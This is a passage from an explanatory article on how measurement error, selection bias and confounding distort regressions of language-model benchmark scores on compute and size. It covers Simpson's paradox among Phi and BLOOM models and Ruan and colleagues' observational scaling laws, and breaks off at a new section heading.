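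None of this establishes what would happen if a developer changed one of these features. For example, if newer developers prefer one type of layer normalisation and also have cleaner data, some of the data's benefit will appear as an effect of normalisation in a regression that lacks a measure of data quality. Adding more columns solves this confounding only if they capture the real cause. The frequency of question words is even less plausible as a cause, since it is a result of training. Liu and colleagues suggest that it reflects training on question-and-answer text, so instructing a finished model to write more questions would presumably not change its ARC score.

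The feature ranking uses Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs according to how much each one moved it. These values describe the fitted trees and would be the same whether a feature caused the score or was only correlated with a cause.

Liu and colleagues recognised that causal claims need experiments, so they trained models of 460 million parameters on different data mixtures and measured loss on the benchmarks. Cutting code from 30% to 10% of the data raised the loss on HumanEval from 1.331 to 1.533 and lowered it on LAMBADA from 3.426 to 3.406. The HumanEval change is large, but the LAMBADA change is only 0.6%, less than the difference two seeds of the same recipe can produce. The test on web text was less clear, because one measure of loss on TruthfulQA was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. The runs also stopped after 10 billion tokens of a schedule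 meant for 100 billion, so they provide little evidence about fully trained models.

### Errors in the records

These regressions treat size, token counts and compute as known, but often they are not. Mertens and colleagues collected token counts by hand from model pages and papers. For 16 models, they relied on outside estimates, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. When they excluded those models, scaling remained the main driver of progress among the highest-scoring models.

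Missing counts matter most at the ends of the range, because the ends largely determine the slope of a fitted line. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) works this out for scaling laws fitted on logarithmic axes, where an error at the centre of the range moves the line up or down without tilting it. The least certain records are often those of the largest closed models, at the top of the range. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, found a statistically significant correlation of 0.56 between size and average score across 17 models, but three of the sizes were estimates for closed models. Among the 14 models with published sizes, no correlation with size was significant.

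*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) points out that even for many open families, developers publish only weights and architectures, so outsiders cannot see how much data and compute went into each model size.

Parameter counts can also mislead, because a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, and these active parameters determine the compute per token. For a model with 1 trillion total parameters and 50 billion active ones, using the total in C = 6ND overstates the compute by a factor of 20. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, counts only the active experts. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial exams, plots scores against total parameters for nine open models and reports a correlation of 0.82. That correlation describes stored model size, and the same plot against compute could look quite different. Since mixture-of-experts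 models tend to be recent and large, using totals shifts points at the large end of the pool to the right and can flatten the trend there.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) notes that recorded training compute is probably only a fraction of the compute a project used, since developers also spend compute on choosing settings. That fraction is unlikely to be the same for every model, which could change the slope. If it were the same, it would shift all the points sideways by the same distance and leave the slope unchanged.

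Synthetic data, text that another model wrote for training, makes the omission larger. Suppose a model with 4 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10²² operations by the usual formula. If a model with 200 billion active parameters wrote 400 billion of those tokens, at 2N operations per token, generating them took 1.6 × 10²³ operations, nearly seven times as many as the training. The formula also leaves out the compute used to generate any discarded drafts and to train the model that wrote the data.

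In Mertens and colleagues' regression, Microsoft appears to use compute 60.5 times more efficiently than small developers. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic text, so some of that apparent efficiency may come from not counting the compute used to generate the text.

Compute figures estimated from benchmark scores are unsuitable for these regressions. Epoch AI sometimes makes such estimates when a developer discloses very little, using S-curves based on Owen's study. Regressing scores on these estimates would partly recover the curves that produced them. Epoch AI marks the estimates in its database and advises researchers to exclude them.

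### How random errors flatten the slope

Random errors in the recorded compute do more than add noise, because they make the fitted slope too shallow. Let x be a model's true log compute and w = x + u the recorded value, where u is an error with an average of zero. Suppose the score y follows a straight line:

y = a + b·x + e,

where e is everything else that affects the score. Assume that u is unrelated to both x and e. The slope of a least-squares regression of y on w is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of w. The covariance is b·var(x), since u is unrelated to everything in y. The variance of w is var(x) + var(u), since the errors add to the spread. The fitted slope is therefore

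b · var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)).

The fraction is below 1 whenever there are errors, because they spread the points horizontally but not vertically, which flattens the fitted line. If true log compute has a standard deviation of 1.0, which is one order of magnitude, and the record error has a standard deviation of 0.3, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.92. A true gain of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute would then appear as 9.2. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) stresses that the flattening remains even with unlimited data, so adding more models would not help.

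An error of 0.3 is a realistic figure for good records. Epoch AI attaches one of three confidence labels to its entries, each with a 90% interval. Treating the errors as normally distributed in log compute gives these factors for a pool in which every record has the same label:

| Epoch AI's label | 90% interval | Error (standard deviation of log₁₀ compute) | Factor if true spread is 1.0 | Factor if true spread is 0.5 |
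|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Likely | within 10 times | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Speculative | within 31 times | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

The last column matters because researchers often narrow the pool, for example to recent models or one size class, and the same errors then do much more harm. Adding terms for developer or family has a similar effect, because only the variation in compute within each group then determines the slope.

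The formula holds only under its assumptions. If a researcher replaces missing token counts with a typical value for models of that size, the true values scatter around the recorded ones and the slope may not flatten at all. Errors that grow with size, such as those from counting inactive parameters, can change the slope in other ways. For logistic models the factor is only approximate, according to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*.

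When a regression has several correlated inputs, errors in one also distort the coefficients of the others. Suppose log size and log tokens each have a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.7 and affect the score equally. If size is exact and log tokens has an error with a standard deviation of 0.6, the fitted effect of tokens falls to 0.59 times its true value and that of size rises to 1.29 times. Size can therefore appear to be the only input that matters because it is the only one researchers know accurately. This may have contributed to the result for the 41 models on false beliefs. When more than one input contains errors, the bias can go in any direction, as *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* explains for studies of diet.

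A slope that is too shallow also makes developers look more efficient than they are. Mertens and colleagues convert a developer's advantage into compute by dividing its coefficient by the slope and raising 10 to that power. Microsoft's coefficient was 1.407, and 1.407/0.789 gives roughly a 60-fold advantage. If the true slope were 0.86, as a factor of 0.92 would imply, the same coefficient would mean about a 43-fold advantage. (The coefficient would change too in a corrected regression, so this shows only how sensitive the conversion is.)

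The flattened slope needs no correction when it is used to predict scores from records with the same kind of errors, because it gives the best predictions from such records. Estimating what ten times more actual compute would achieve requires dividing the slope by the factor, which requires an estimate of var(u). Epidemiologists get this estimate by measuring some people twice, and *Reflection on modern methods* covers how many people such a check needs. For language models, the nearest equivalent is to estimate compute both from the operation count and from the hardware and training time, for models whose developers disclose enough to do both.

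## How the choice of available models distorts a trend

A pooled slope could be unreliable even if the compute figures were exact, because the pool includes only models that developers chose to release and describe. Selection bias is the error that results when those models differ from the ones a researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Confounding occurs when something that varies with scale, such as release date or data quality, also affects the score.

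### What stays out of the pool

Developers train far more than they publish. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on compute for research and development with the cost of the final training runs behind their released models. The final runs took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Outsiders don't know how much went to each, so they can't tell how many finished models stayed private.

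Trial runs also filter recipes, because those that fail at small scale rarely reach full size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calling such experiments essential before a long and costly run. A pooled trend therefore measures the effect of scale on recipes that had already passed a test, and scaling up an untested recipe could gain less.

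Developers may withhold a large model because it performs poorly. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which each use 17 billion active parameters per token. It held back the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth, which it said was still training. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that engineers had struggled to improve the model substantially. Analytics India Magazine later cited a New York Times report that Meta had finished training Behemoth and withheld it for poor internal performance. Meta did not comment on the Journal's report, and its own announcement had claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several maths and science tests. If the press accounts are right, the pool of available models lacks a very large one because it gained too little from its size. According to The Decoder, Anthropic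 also never released Claude 3.5 Opus, which was larger than the models it did release in that series.

A regression on compute also excludes models whose developers do not disclose token counts. In the table of base models that Ruan and colleagues compiled, Mistral 7B has no compute figure, so any fit on compute has to omit it, even though it is one of the strongest models of its size. It scores 64% on MMLU, against 44% for Llama 2 7B.

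Companies can also retire closed models years after release, and researchers then can't run new benchmarks on them. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that this happened to two versions of GPT-3.5 that earlier researchers had compared.

### Release dates and distillation

Small models are cheaper and quicker to train, so a new recipe often appears at small sizes first, as it did with Llama 4. The largest models in a pool at a given time may therefore have older recipes than the small ones, which flattens the trend. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* suggests that small models improve quickly, with capabilities of the best models likely to reach open models that run on a personal computer in less than a year.

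The effect depends on how a researcher measures scale. In the table by Ruan and colleagues, MMLU rises by 26 points from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 70B, and by 13 points from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3 70B. A pool containing only Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B would show a gain of 3 points for nearly nine times the parameters. Measuring scale by compute instead of parameters removes most of this distortion. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion, so the two models used similar amounts of compute, at 720 × 10²¹ and 840 × 10²¹ operations.

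Compute alone does not determine a model's score. Gemma 7B, from 2024, scores 66% with 252 × 10²¹ operations, while LLaMA 65B, from 2023, scores 64% with 548 × 10²¹. Training compute also does not always grow over time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT before GPT-5, but not with GPT-5.

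Release order can mislead even within one developer's models. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how unusual the one-word answers of 105 models were, using prompts such as naming a language or a dance. Among 58 models from six developers, later releases tended to give less unusual answers, with a barely significant correlation of −0.27 within developers' series (p = 0.042). But release order mixed small models with flagships. When the analysis compared only models of the same tier, the correlation shrank to −0.12 and was no longer significant. The apparent trend could largely reflect when each developer released models of different sizes.

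In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, so the small model's score depends on compute missing from its own record. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes Behemoth as the teacher of Scout and Maverick. Training a student with 17 billion active parameters takes 6 × 17 = 102 billion operations per token. Running a teacher with 288 billion active parameters on the same token, without training it, takes 2 × 288 = 576 billion, more than five times as many.

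How much of the teacher's compute to count toward the student is partly a matter of convention. Meta, quoted in Capacity's *Meet Meta's Llama 4*, explains that distilling during pretraining spread the compute for the teacher's calculations on most of the students' data. Meta ran extra passes only for new data. A researcher could reasonably count all of the teacher's compute toward Scout, a share of it, or only the extra passes.

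Some companies also distill models made by other companies. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, for this purpose. In their statistical model, Cai and colleagues assume that the scores of different families are independent once each family's own ability is taken into account. That assumption is harder to defend if one family learned from another.

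### A reversal in published data

Four models from the table by Ruan and colleagues show how much confounding can distort a trend. Two belong to Microsoft's Phi family and two to BLOOM, an open multilingual family.

| Model | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.17 | 0.439 |
| Phi-2 | 22.68 | 0.579 |
| BLOOM-7B | 14.53 | 0.263 |
| BLOOM-176B | 386.5 | 0.309 |

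From Phi-1.5 to Phi-2, log₁₀ compute rises by 1.29 and the score by 0.140, a slope of +0.11 per tenfold increase in compute. From BLOOM-7B to BLOOM-176B, log₁₀ compute rises by 1.42 and the score by 0.046, a slope of +0.03. A least-squares line through all four models has a slope of −0.04. Interpreted causally, that slope would mean that a tenfold increase in compute lowers a model's score by 0.04.

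Trends that disappear or reverse when someone pools groups are examples of Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), Blyth gave the paradox its name in 1972, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. It arises here because the pooled slope is a weighted average of two different slopes:

pooled slope = w · (slope within families) + (1 − w) · (slope between family averages).

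The weight w is the share of the variation in log compute that lies within families, here 0.58. The slope within families is +0.07, the same as in a regression with a separate intercept for each family and one shared slope. The slope between the two family averages is −0.19, because Phi averages 51% with little compute and BLOOM averages 29% with much more. The pooled slope is the weighted sum, 0.58 × 0.07 − 0.42 × 0.19, or about −0.04.

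At equal compute, the line for Phi lies 30 points above the line for BLOOM. Part of the gap arises because BLOOM's developers spent some of its compute on many languages, while MMLU is in English. The table also understates Phi's compute because it omits the generation of synthetic training text. In the extreme case, if a model with 200 billion active parameters had written every token that Phi trained on, that would add 60 × 10²¹ operations to Phi-1.5 and 560 × 10²¹ to Phi-2. The pooled slope would change from −0.04 to +0.12, but the slope fitted with a separate level for each family would stay at +0.07. This is because the addition moves both Phi models to the right by broadly similar distances on the logarithmic scale, and the Phi family's level absorbs most of that shift.

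Whether BLOOM or Phi gains more from compute also depends on the scale used for scores. Phi gains more in accuracy, but BLOOM-7B scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing, where accuracy curves are flat. On the log-odds scale, after a correction for guessing, BLOOM gains more, with a slope of 1.13 against 0.65 for Phi. The pooled line still falls on this scale, although both families improve with compute.

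These four models are an extreme selection. In large pools the slope is usually positive, as in the regression by Mertens and colleagues. Confounding there makes the slope too steep or too shallow, which is harder to notice than a wrong sign.

Reversals have also appeared in other pooled collections of networks. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) studied about 150 image-recognition models in groups of equal depth. On one of the contest's two tasks, a measure of the size of a network's weights tended to rise with accuracy within the groups but fell with accuracy across all the models. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) found a similar reversal among translation models when the set included models trained with unusually large learning rates. Developers would normally discard such runs, so their filtering can sometimes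 prevent a reversal as well as cause one.

Adding one model to a comparison can show that an apparent effect of size is mostly a difference between model families. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reported gains in correct answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, of 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Those two results alone could have been mistaken for an effect of size, but Qwen3-4B, which is larger than both, gained only 5.8 points. More than doubling the size within the Qwen family therefore added 1.4 points, and the rest of the gap came from differences between the families.

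### Selection on the score itself

Suppose a developer tries three versions of a recipe at each of two model sizes. The small models score 30, 40 and 50, and the large ones score 50, 60 and 70. The averages are 40 and 60, a gap of 20 points. If the developer releases only models that score 45 or more, the public sees one small model at 50 and all three large ones, which still average 60. The gap shrinks to 10 points because the cutoff removes only small models.

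A different release rule can make the trend too steep instead. If the developer releases every small model but requires a large one to reach 55 to justify its running costs, the released large models average 65 and the gap widens to 25. The reports about Behemoth fit this rule better. Without knowing the rule, a researcher cannot tell whether the released models make the trend too shallow or too steep.

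Family effects, the terms that give each family its own level, do not correct the bias from choosing which models to release by their scores. All six models in the example belong to one family, so a family term shifts them equally and the gap stays at 10 points. Family effects would help only if the three versions were separate families, each with a constant advantage over the next. The gap would then be the full 20 points in the one family that released both sizes. Real scores also vary from run to run, and a developer who withholds unlucky runs biases the slope within the family too.

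Liu and colleagues looked for a related bias in their analysis of 92 base models. They acknowledged that architectures that performed badly may never be recorded, and called these cases "inherently unobservable". They instead tested whether the architectural effects they could see were larger on benchmarks with noisier estimates, a common sign of exaggeration in published results. To correct for this, they regressed the estimated effects on their standard errors and extrapolated to a standard error of zero. The corrected effects were small, with the three largest between about 1.5 and 3.4 points of accuracy. The test is weak because it used about six benchmarks per feature, all measured on the same models.

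### Shared ancestors and single runs

The tuned variants on leaderboards can be more than one step removed from a shared base model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) traced 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture to six base models trained from scratch, and some of the 21 were fine-tunes of fine-tunes. Developers don't always declare a model's ancestry, but the paper's tests can detect it from the models themselves. The tests showed that a leaked 70-billion-parameter model from Mistral was not independent of Llama 2 70B.

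Each extra variant of a base model adds little information about scale. If each base has m variants, and ρ is the correlation between the parts of their scores that the regression leaves unexplained, then n models are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating the compute slope. The 770 leaderboard models in the regression by Mertens and colleagues average 3.65 per base. With a correlation of 0.8, they would be worth about 247 independent models, and a fit that treated all 770 as independent would report a standard error 1.8 times too small. Popularity adds a bias on top, since people tend to fine-tune base models that already score well.

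Most sizes in a family are trained only once, so random variation in that run affects the estimated slope. If scores varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, BLOOM's slope of 3.2 points per tenfold increase in compute would have a standard deviation of about 2. Michaelov and colleagues argue that several runs of one model with different random seeds support stronger inferences, but such sets are rare. *PolyPythias* (2025) studies stability and outliers across fifty pretraining runs, but nobody is likely to repeat a run of BLOOM's size to measure noise.

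When a trend is estimated from few models, the choice of which to include can largely determine the result. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied why small models repeat an action they have just seen fail, and extrapolated the size at which the effect would cross a threshold. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates from 20 billion to 79 billion parameters, a range "decided by which six checkpoints happened to be affordable". The paper bases its claim about scale on comparisons within model families and uses the pooled fit only to describe the trend's direction.

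### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Distortion it addresses | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A level for each family | Stable differences in data, architecture and uncounted compute | Selection on the score, and recipe changes within a family | Families with only one size add nothing to the slope, and errors in compute flatten it more |
| A release-date term | Recipes that improve steadily across the field | Differences between developers at the same date | Date and compute often rise together, so their effects are hard to separate |
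| Weighting | Many variants of one base, or too many models of one size | Kinds of model that developers never release | Needs the models' ancestry or release probabilities, and makes estimates noisier |
| Restriction to one family | Differences between families, including distillation across them | Lucky runs, unreleased sizes and a teacher's uncounted compute | Usually three to five sizes, and conclusions about one recipe |
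| Bounds | Selection on the score | Confounding | Wide ranges, and facts about unreleased models |

A release-date term makes a difference only where models of the same scale have improved over time. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models' answers to moral dilemmas were from people's answers. Adding release date to a regression on size did not improve the fit (p = 0.76), and the residuals had a correlation of only 0.05 with date. On competition mathematics, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that newer models scored above the old curve at the same compute. A date term can also absorb part of the effect of compute, because release dates are exact and compute figures contain errors.

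Weighting works well for duplicates. If one base model has nine variants that each score 60 and another has a single variant at 40, the plain average is 58, while giving each base equal weight yields 50. To correct for selection on the score, the usual approach is to weight each released model by one divided by its chance of release, so that it also represents similar models that stayed private. This fails when models below a cutoff are never released. In the earlier example, the small models at 30 and 40 had no chance of release, and no weight on the released model at 50 can make up for their absence.

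A researcher can put bounds on the gap without guessing the missing scores. Suppose the researcher knows that the developer trained three small models and withheld two for scoring below 45. Guessing on a four-option test earns about 25, so those two probably scored between 25 and 45. The small models' average then lies between 33 and 47, and the gap to the large models between 13 and 27 points. That range contains the true gap of 20 and excludes the gap of 10 between the released models. Computing it requires knowing the cutoff and the number of withheld models, and developers seldom publish either.

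## Predicting capabilities from public benchmark scores

Training compute is a poor common scale for models from different developers. Some compute records are missing, others contain large errors, and BLOOM scores far below Phi at the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore replace compute with scores on standard benchmarks, which anyone can measure on a finished model. They use those scores to predict how the model will do on a harder or more expensive test. They call the fitted curves observational scaling laws because the method uses existing models instead of new training runs.

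The method assumes that a model's score on almost any test depends on a few underlying capabilities. Let S be a short list of numbers that measure them. Within a family f, each number rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ_f · log C + ν_f.

Here θ_f sets how fast the family's capabilities grow, and ν_f sets their level. The score on a given test then depends only on S:

score = σ(β · S + α).

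β holds one weight for each capability, and α sets the general level of scores on the test. Both belong to the test and are the same for every family. Two models with the same S therefore get the same predicted score, however differently their developers trained them.

### From a table of scores to three components

To measure S, Ruan and colleagues built a table with a row for each of their 77 base models and a column for each of eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HumanEval, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande and XWinograd. HellaSwag and Winogrande test common sense, and XWinograd is a multilingual relative of Winogrande. Most scores came from public leaderboards, and the team ran the missing tests with the same procedures. They estimated the remaining entries, less than 1% of the table, from the other scores.

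They then reduced the eight columns to three with principal component analysis. Each model is a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. With only two axes, MMLU and HellaSwag, the points would form a long thin cloud, because models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's value on it is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores. Because the cloud is thin, this one number can replace the two scores with little loss of information. With all eight benchmarks, the second and third components are each the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the earlier ones.

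The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and the first three for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

The 97% figure is for all benchmarks combined, and individual benchmarks may fit less well. The team subtracted each benchmark's average but did not rescale the scores, so benchmarks with a wider spread count for more. HellaSwag scores in the table range from 27% to 89%, while TruthfulQA scores range only from 32% to 60%. Three components could therefore miss much of the difference between models on TruthfulQA and still reach 97% overall.

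The first component is useful across a wider range of models than any single benchmark. Small models score near chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and large ones score near the maximum on HellaSwag and Winogrande, but the first component keeps rising across at least five orders of magnitude of compute.

The first component also rises nearly linearly with log compute within each family trained with a single recipe. R² is above 0.9, even for BLOOM and for StarCoder, a family trained on code. The fit is looser for the other two components. In families this small, an R² of 0.9 is weaker evidence of a linear trend than it sounds, because any three values that increase across sizes equally spaced in log compute give an R² of at least 0.75.

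### Fitting the target score

The last step fits an S-curve that turns the three components into a score on the target test. It has three weights, a constant α and a number h between 0.8 and 1 that allows for a floor above zero (h came out as 1 in most fits). Because each component is itself a weighted sum of benchmark scores, the result can be written directly in terms of those scores. For GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the fitted formula is

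ln(y/(1 − y)) = 5.03·MMLU + 2.04·ARC − 0.10·HellaSwag + 0.96·Winogrande + 1.75·TruthfulQA − 2.39·XWinograd + 2.58·HumanEval − 4.77,

where y is accuracy and all scores run from 0 to 1. GSM8K itself is absent, because the team removed it from the inputs before predicting it. For Llama 2 7B, the right-hand side comes to −1.64, a predicted accuracy of about 16%.

### Equivalent compute

The right-hand side of that formula, called P here, has no natural unit. Ruan and colleagues convert it into operations by choosing a reference family. Substituting the first equation of the method into P = β · S + α gives, for models in family f,

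P = w · log C + b, with w = β · θ_f and b = β · ν_f + α.

Their reference family is Llama 2, and they find w and b by drawing a straight line through its models. For any other model, they then solve for the compute at which a Llama 2 model would have the same P:

log C̄ = (P − b)/w.

A model's Llama-2-equivalent compute, C̄, satisfies P = w log C̄ + b. For GSM8K with chain of thought, w is 2.04 and b is −5.53, with logarithms to base 10 and compute in units of 10²¹ operations. Phi-2 has P = 0.81, so log C̄ is about 3.11 and C̄ is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Its recorded training compute is 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than a fiftieth of its Llama-2-equivalent compute.

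The table repeats this calculation for three models and four targets, using the published formulas and scores. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks.

| Model | Recorded compute (10²¹) | Equivalent compute: GSM8K, chain of thought | BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought | 2-digit multiplication | 3-digit subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84 | 80 | 75 | 76 | 74 |
| Phi-2 | 23 | 1,300 | 920 | 270 | 84 |
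| BLOOM-176B | 387 | 37 | 53 | 49 | 50 |

Phi-2's equivalent compute is about 15 times larger for school mathematics than for subtraction, so the number applies only to a model on one task. It is a predicted score converted into units of Llama 2 training compute, and if the prediction is wrong, the equivalent compute is wrong too. It also doesn't measure the resources used to make Phi-2.

The conversion uses only three Llama 2 models, trained with 84 × 10²¹ to 840 × 10²¹ operations. Phi-2's value for GSM8K is above this range, and BLOOM's values are below it.

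### Tests on stronger models

In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the performance of the 30 models trained with more. They computed the principal components from the 47 models alone, so the other 30 could not influence them. For comparison, they fitted S-curves that predicted performance from training compute or from parameter count.

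**Tasks with sudden jumps.** Earlier researchers called some BIG-Bench tasks "emergent" because scores stayed near chance in small models and then rose sharply in larger ones. The team tested four of these tasks, which were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Many models below the usual cutoff were already near perfect on the two arithmetic tasks, so for those the team lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value. They also removed GSM8K from the inputs because that benchmark may already cover such arithmetic.

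The components predicted the stronger models much better than compute or size did, even though most models in the fits performed poorly. The word-unscrambling curve is smooth but steep, with 9% accuracy at the compute of Llama 2 7B and 44% at that of Llama 2 70B. Researchers with only five models across many orders of magnitude could easily mistake this rise for a jump. The prediction was less accurate for transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, and Ruan and colleagues suggest that their eight benchmarks may not cover the skill it needs.

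**Agents.** AgentBench and AgentBoard test models on tasks that require many actions. The team used instruction-tuned models, including closed ones whose compute is unknown, so it could not compare its predictions with a compute curve. It held out the top 10% of models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate, although the best model in each fit scored more than 10% lower than the held-out models.

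Holding out 10% of the instruction-tuned models is a weak test because the paper lists only 27, so the held-out set has at most three. When 20% of the AgentBench models were held out instead, the curve somewhat underestimated the stronger ones.

**Chain-of-thought gains.** A researcher with a new prompting method wants to know whether its benefit will last as models improve. The team fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with plain prompting and another to scores with chain of thought. A third covered self-consistency, which samples five chains of thought and combines their answers. The gaps between the curves show how each benefit changes:

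| Position on the Llama 2 scale | Plain prompting | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6% | 17% | 18% |
| 70B | 17% | 61% | 66% |

Under the published formulas, chain of thought adds about 10 points at the lower position and 44 at the higher, while self-consistency adds about 1 point and 5 points. Compute and parameter count gave less reliable predictions for all three.

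Compute did nearly as well in one case, predicting the average score over all the BIG-Bench Hard tasks with reasonable accuracy, although it failed to capture Phi's performance. Ruan and colleagues suspect that averaging removed much of the noise, which fits Owen's finding that averages are easier to forecast than single tasks.

On the emergent tasks, the team varied the cutoff so that the held-out share of models ranged from 60% down to 5%, and the components still had much lower overall error in seven of eight setups. Extrapolating from compute within a single family usually required at least five models and was still erratic. Forecasts from Qwen1.5 and from OPT were each accurate on one task and poor on another.

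### Reading the weights

Ruan and colleagues also interpret the fitted weights. HumanEval, a test of short programs, has the largest weight in both agent formulas (2.63 and 3.36), and they conclude that programming ability drives agent performance. The formula for three-digit subtraction is a reason to be cautious about such interpretations. Its largest weight, 34.3, is on XWinograd, the multilingual common-sense test, while Winogrande has a weight of −8.0. Both tests use similar pronoun puzzles, so these weights are unlikely to show how each skill affects subtraction.

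Such weights arise because benchmark scores rise and fall together. Many weightings therefore fit the weaker models almost equally well, and small quirks in the data determine which one the regression produces. The predictions can still be good, because the same benchmarks usually rise together in the held-out models too. For a model that improved only on XWinograd, the subtraction formula would probably predict a large gain that did not occur. The agent weights are less extreme but have the same problem.

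### Predictions fixed in May 2024

The holdout tests had a weakness. Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, so results on held-out models influenced the method. To guard against this, they published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on new models four months later. (They corrected a minor error in July, which changed some numbers slightly, so the formulas now in the paper may differ a little from the originals.)

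By 1 September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The formulas for the emergent tasks still extrapolated accurately, even to the 405-billion-parameter model. The GSM8K formulas gave reasonable forecasts with chain of thought. With plain prompting, the forecasts were somewhat off, but they followed the general trend and were more accurate than forecasts based on compute.

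The team also fitted new curves to three harder tests, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. These curves again predicted scores better than compute did, but they needed a higher cutoff because too few weak models scored above chance. The team left out two other tests because open models did too poorly on them, and MMLU-Pro because it is trivially easy to predict from MMLU. The method works only for tests that at least some available models can partly do.

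The September check used the new models' own benchmark scores as inputs, so it shows only that the relation between easy and hard benchmarks held for four more months of releases. Forecasting Llama 3.1 405B's scores before Meta trained it would also have required the method's first equation, which links a family's compute to its capabilities, and an estimate of that link from the family's smaller models.

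### Choosing 8 to 20 models

Running a new test on 77 models is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues looked for small sets that give nearly the same curve. They borrowed a criterion from the theory of experimental design, called V-optimality. Let S now be the table of component values for all models and S_M the same table for a chosen subset. They choose the subset that minimises

Tr(SᵀS · (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹),

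which is proportional to the expected prediction error over all models when only the subset is used in the fit. No scores on the new test are necessary, so a researcher can choose the models before running anything.

With a single component, the expression is the sum of squared component values over all models divided by the same sum over the chosen models. Suppose five models have component values of −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, with squares that add up to 20. Choosing the models at −3 and 3 gives 20/18, or about 1.1, while choosing those at −1 and 1 gives 20/2, or 10. The outer models give the lower value because models far from the average determine a fitted line much more precisely.

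The team selected whole families and tried every combination of the 21 within each budget, always keeping Llama 2. On the GSM8K curves, 12 well-chosen models out of the 47 gave about the same predictions as all 47. Random sets of 16 or more did much worse. Each column of the table shows which models from each family belong to one of their recommended sets:

| Family | Set of 8 | Set of 12 | Set of 20 | Set of 12, none above 7B |
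|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 7B, 13B, 70B | 7B, 13B, 70B | 7B |
| LLaMA | – | – | – | 7B |
| Llama 3 | – | 8B, 70B | – | – |
| CodeLlama | – | – | 7B, 13B, 34B, 70B | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder | – | 1.3B, 6.7B, 33B | 1.3B, 6.7B, 33B | 1.3B, 6.7B |
| Falcon | – | 1B, 7B, 40B, 180B | 1B, 7B, 40B, 180B | 1B, 7B |
| Gemma | – | – | – | 2B, 7B |
| Mixtral | 8x7B | – | 8x7B | – |
| MPT | 7B, 30B | – | 7B, 30B | 7B |
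| Phi | 1.5, 2 | – | – | 1.5, 2 |
| Qwen | – | – | 7B, 14B, 72B | 7B |

The lists date from 2024, so anyone studying newer models should rerun the selection on a newer pool. The criterion limits only the effect of noise and assumes the S-curve is correct. Unusual models such as Phi are especially useful if one curve fits every family, but especially harmful if not.

### Do benchmarks only predict benchmarks?

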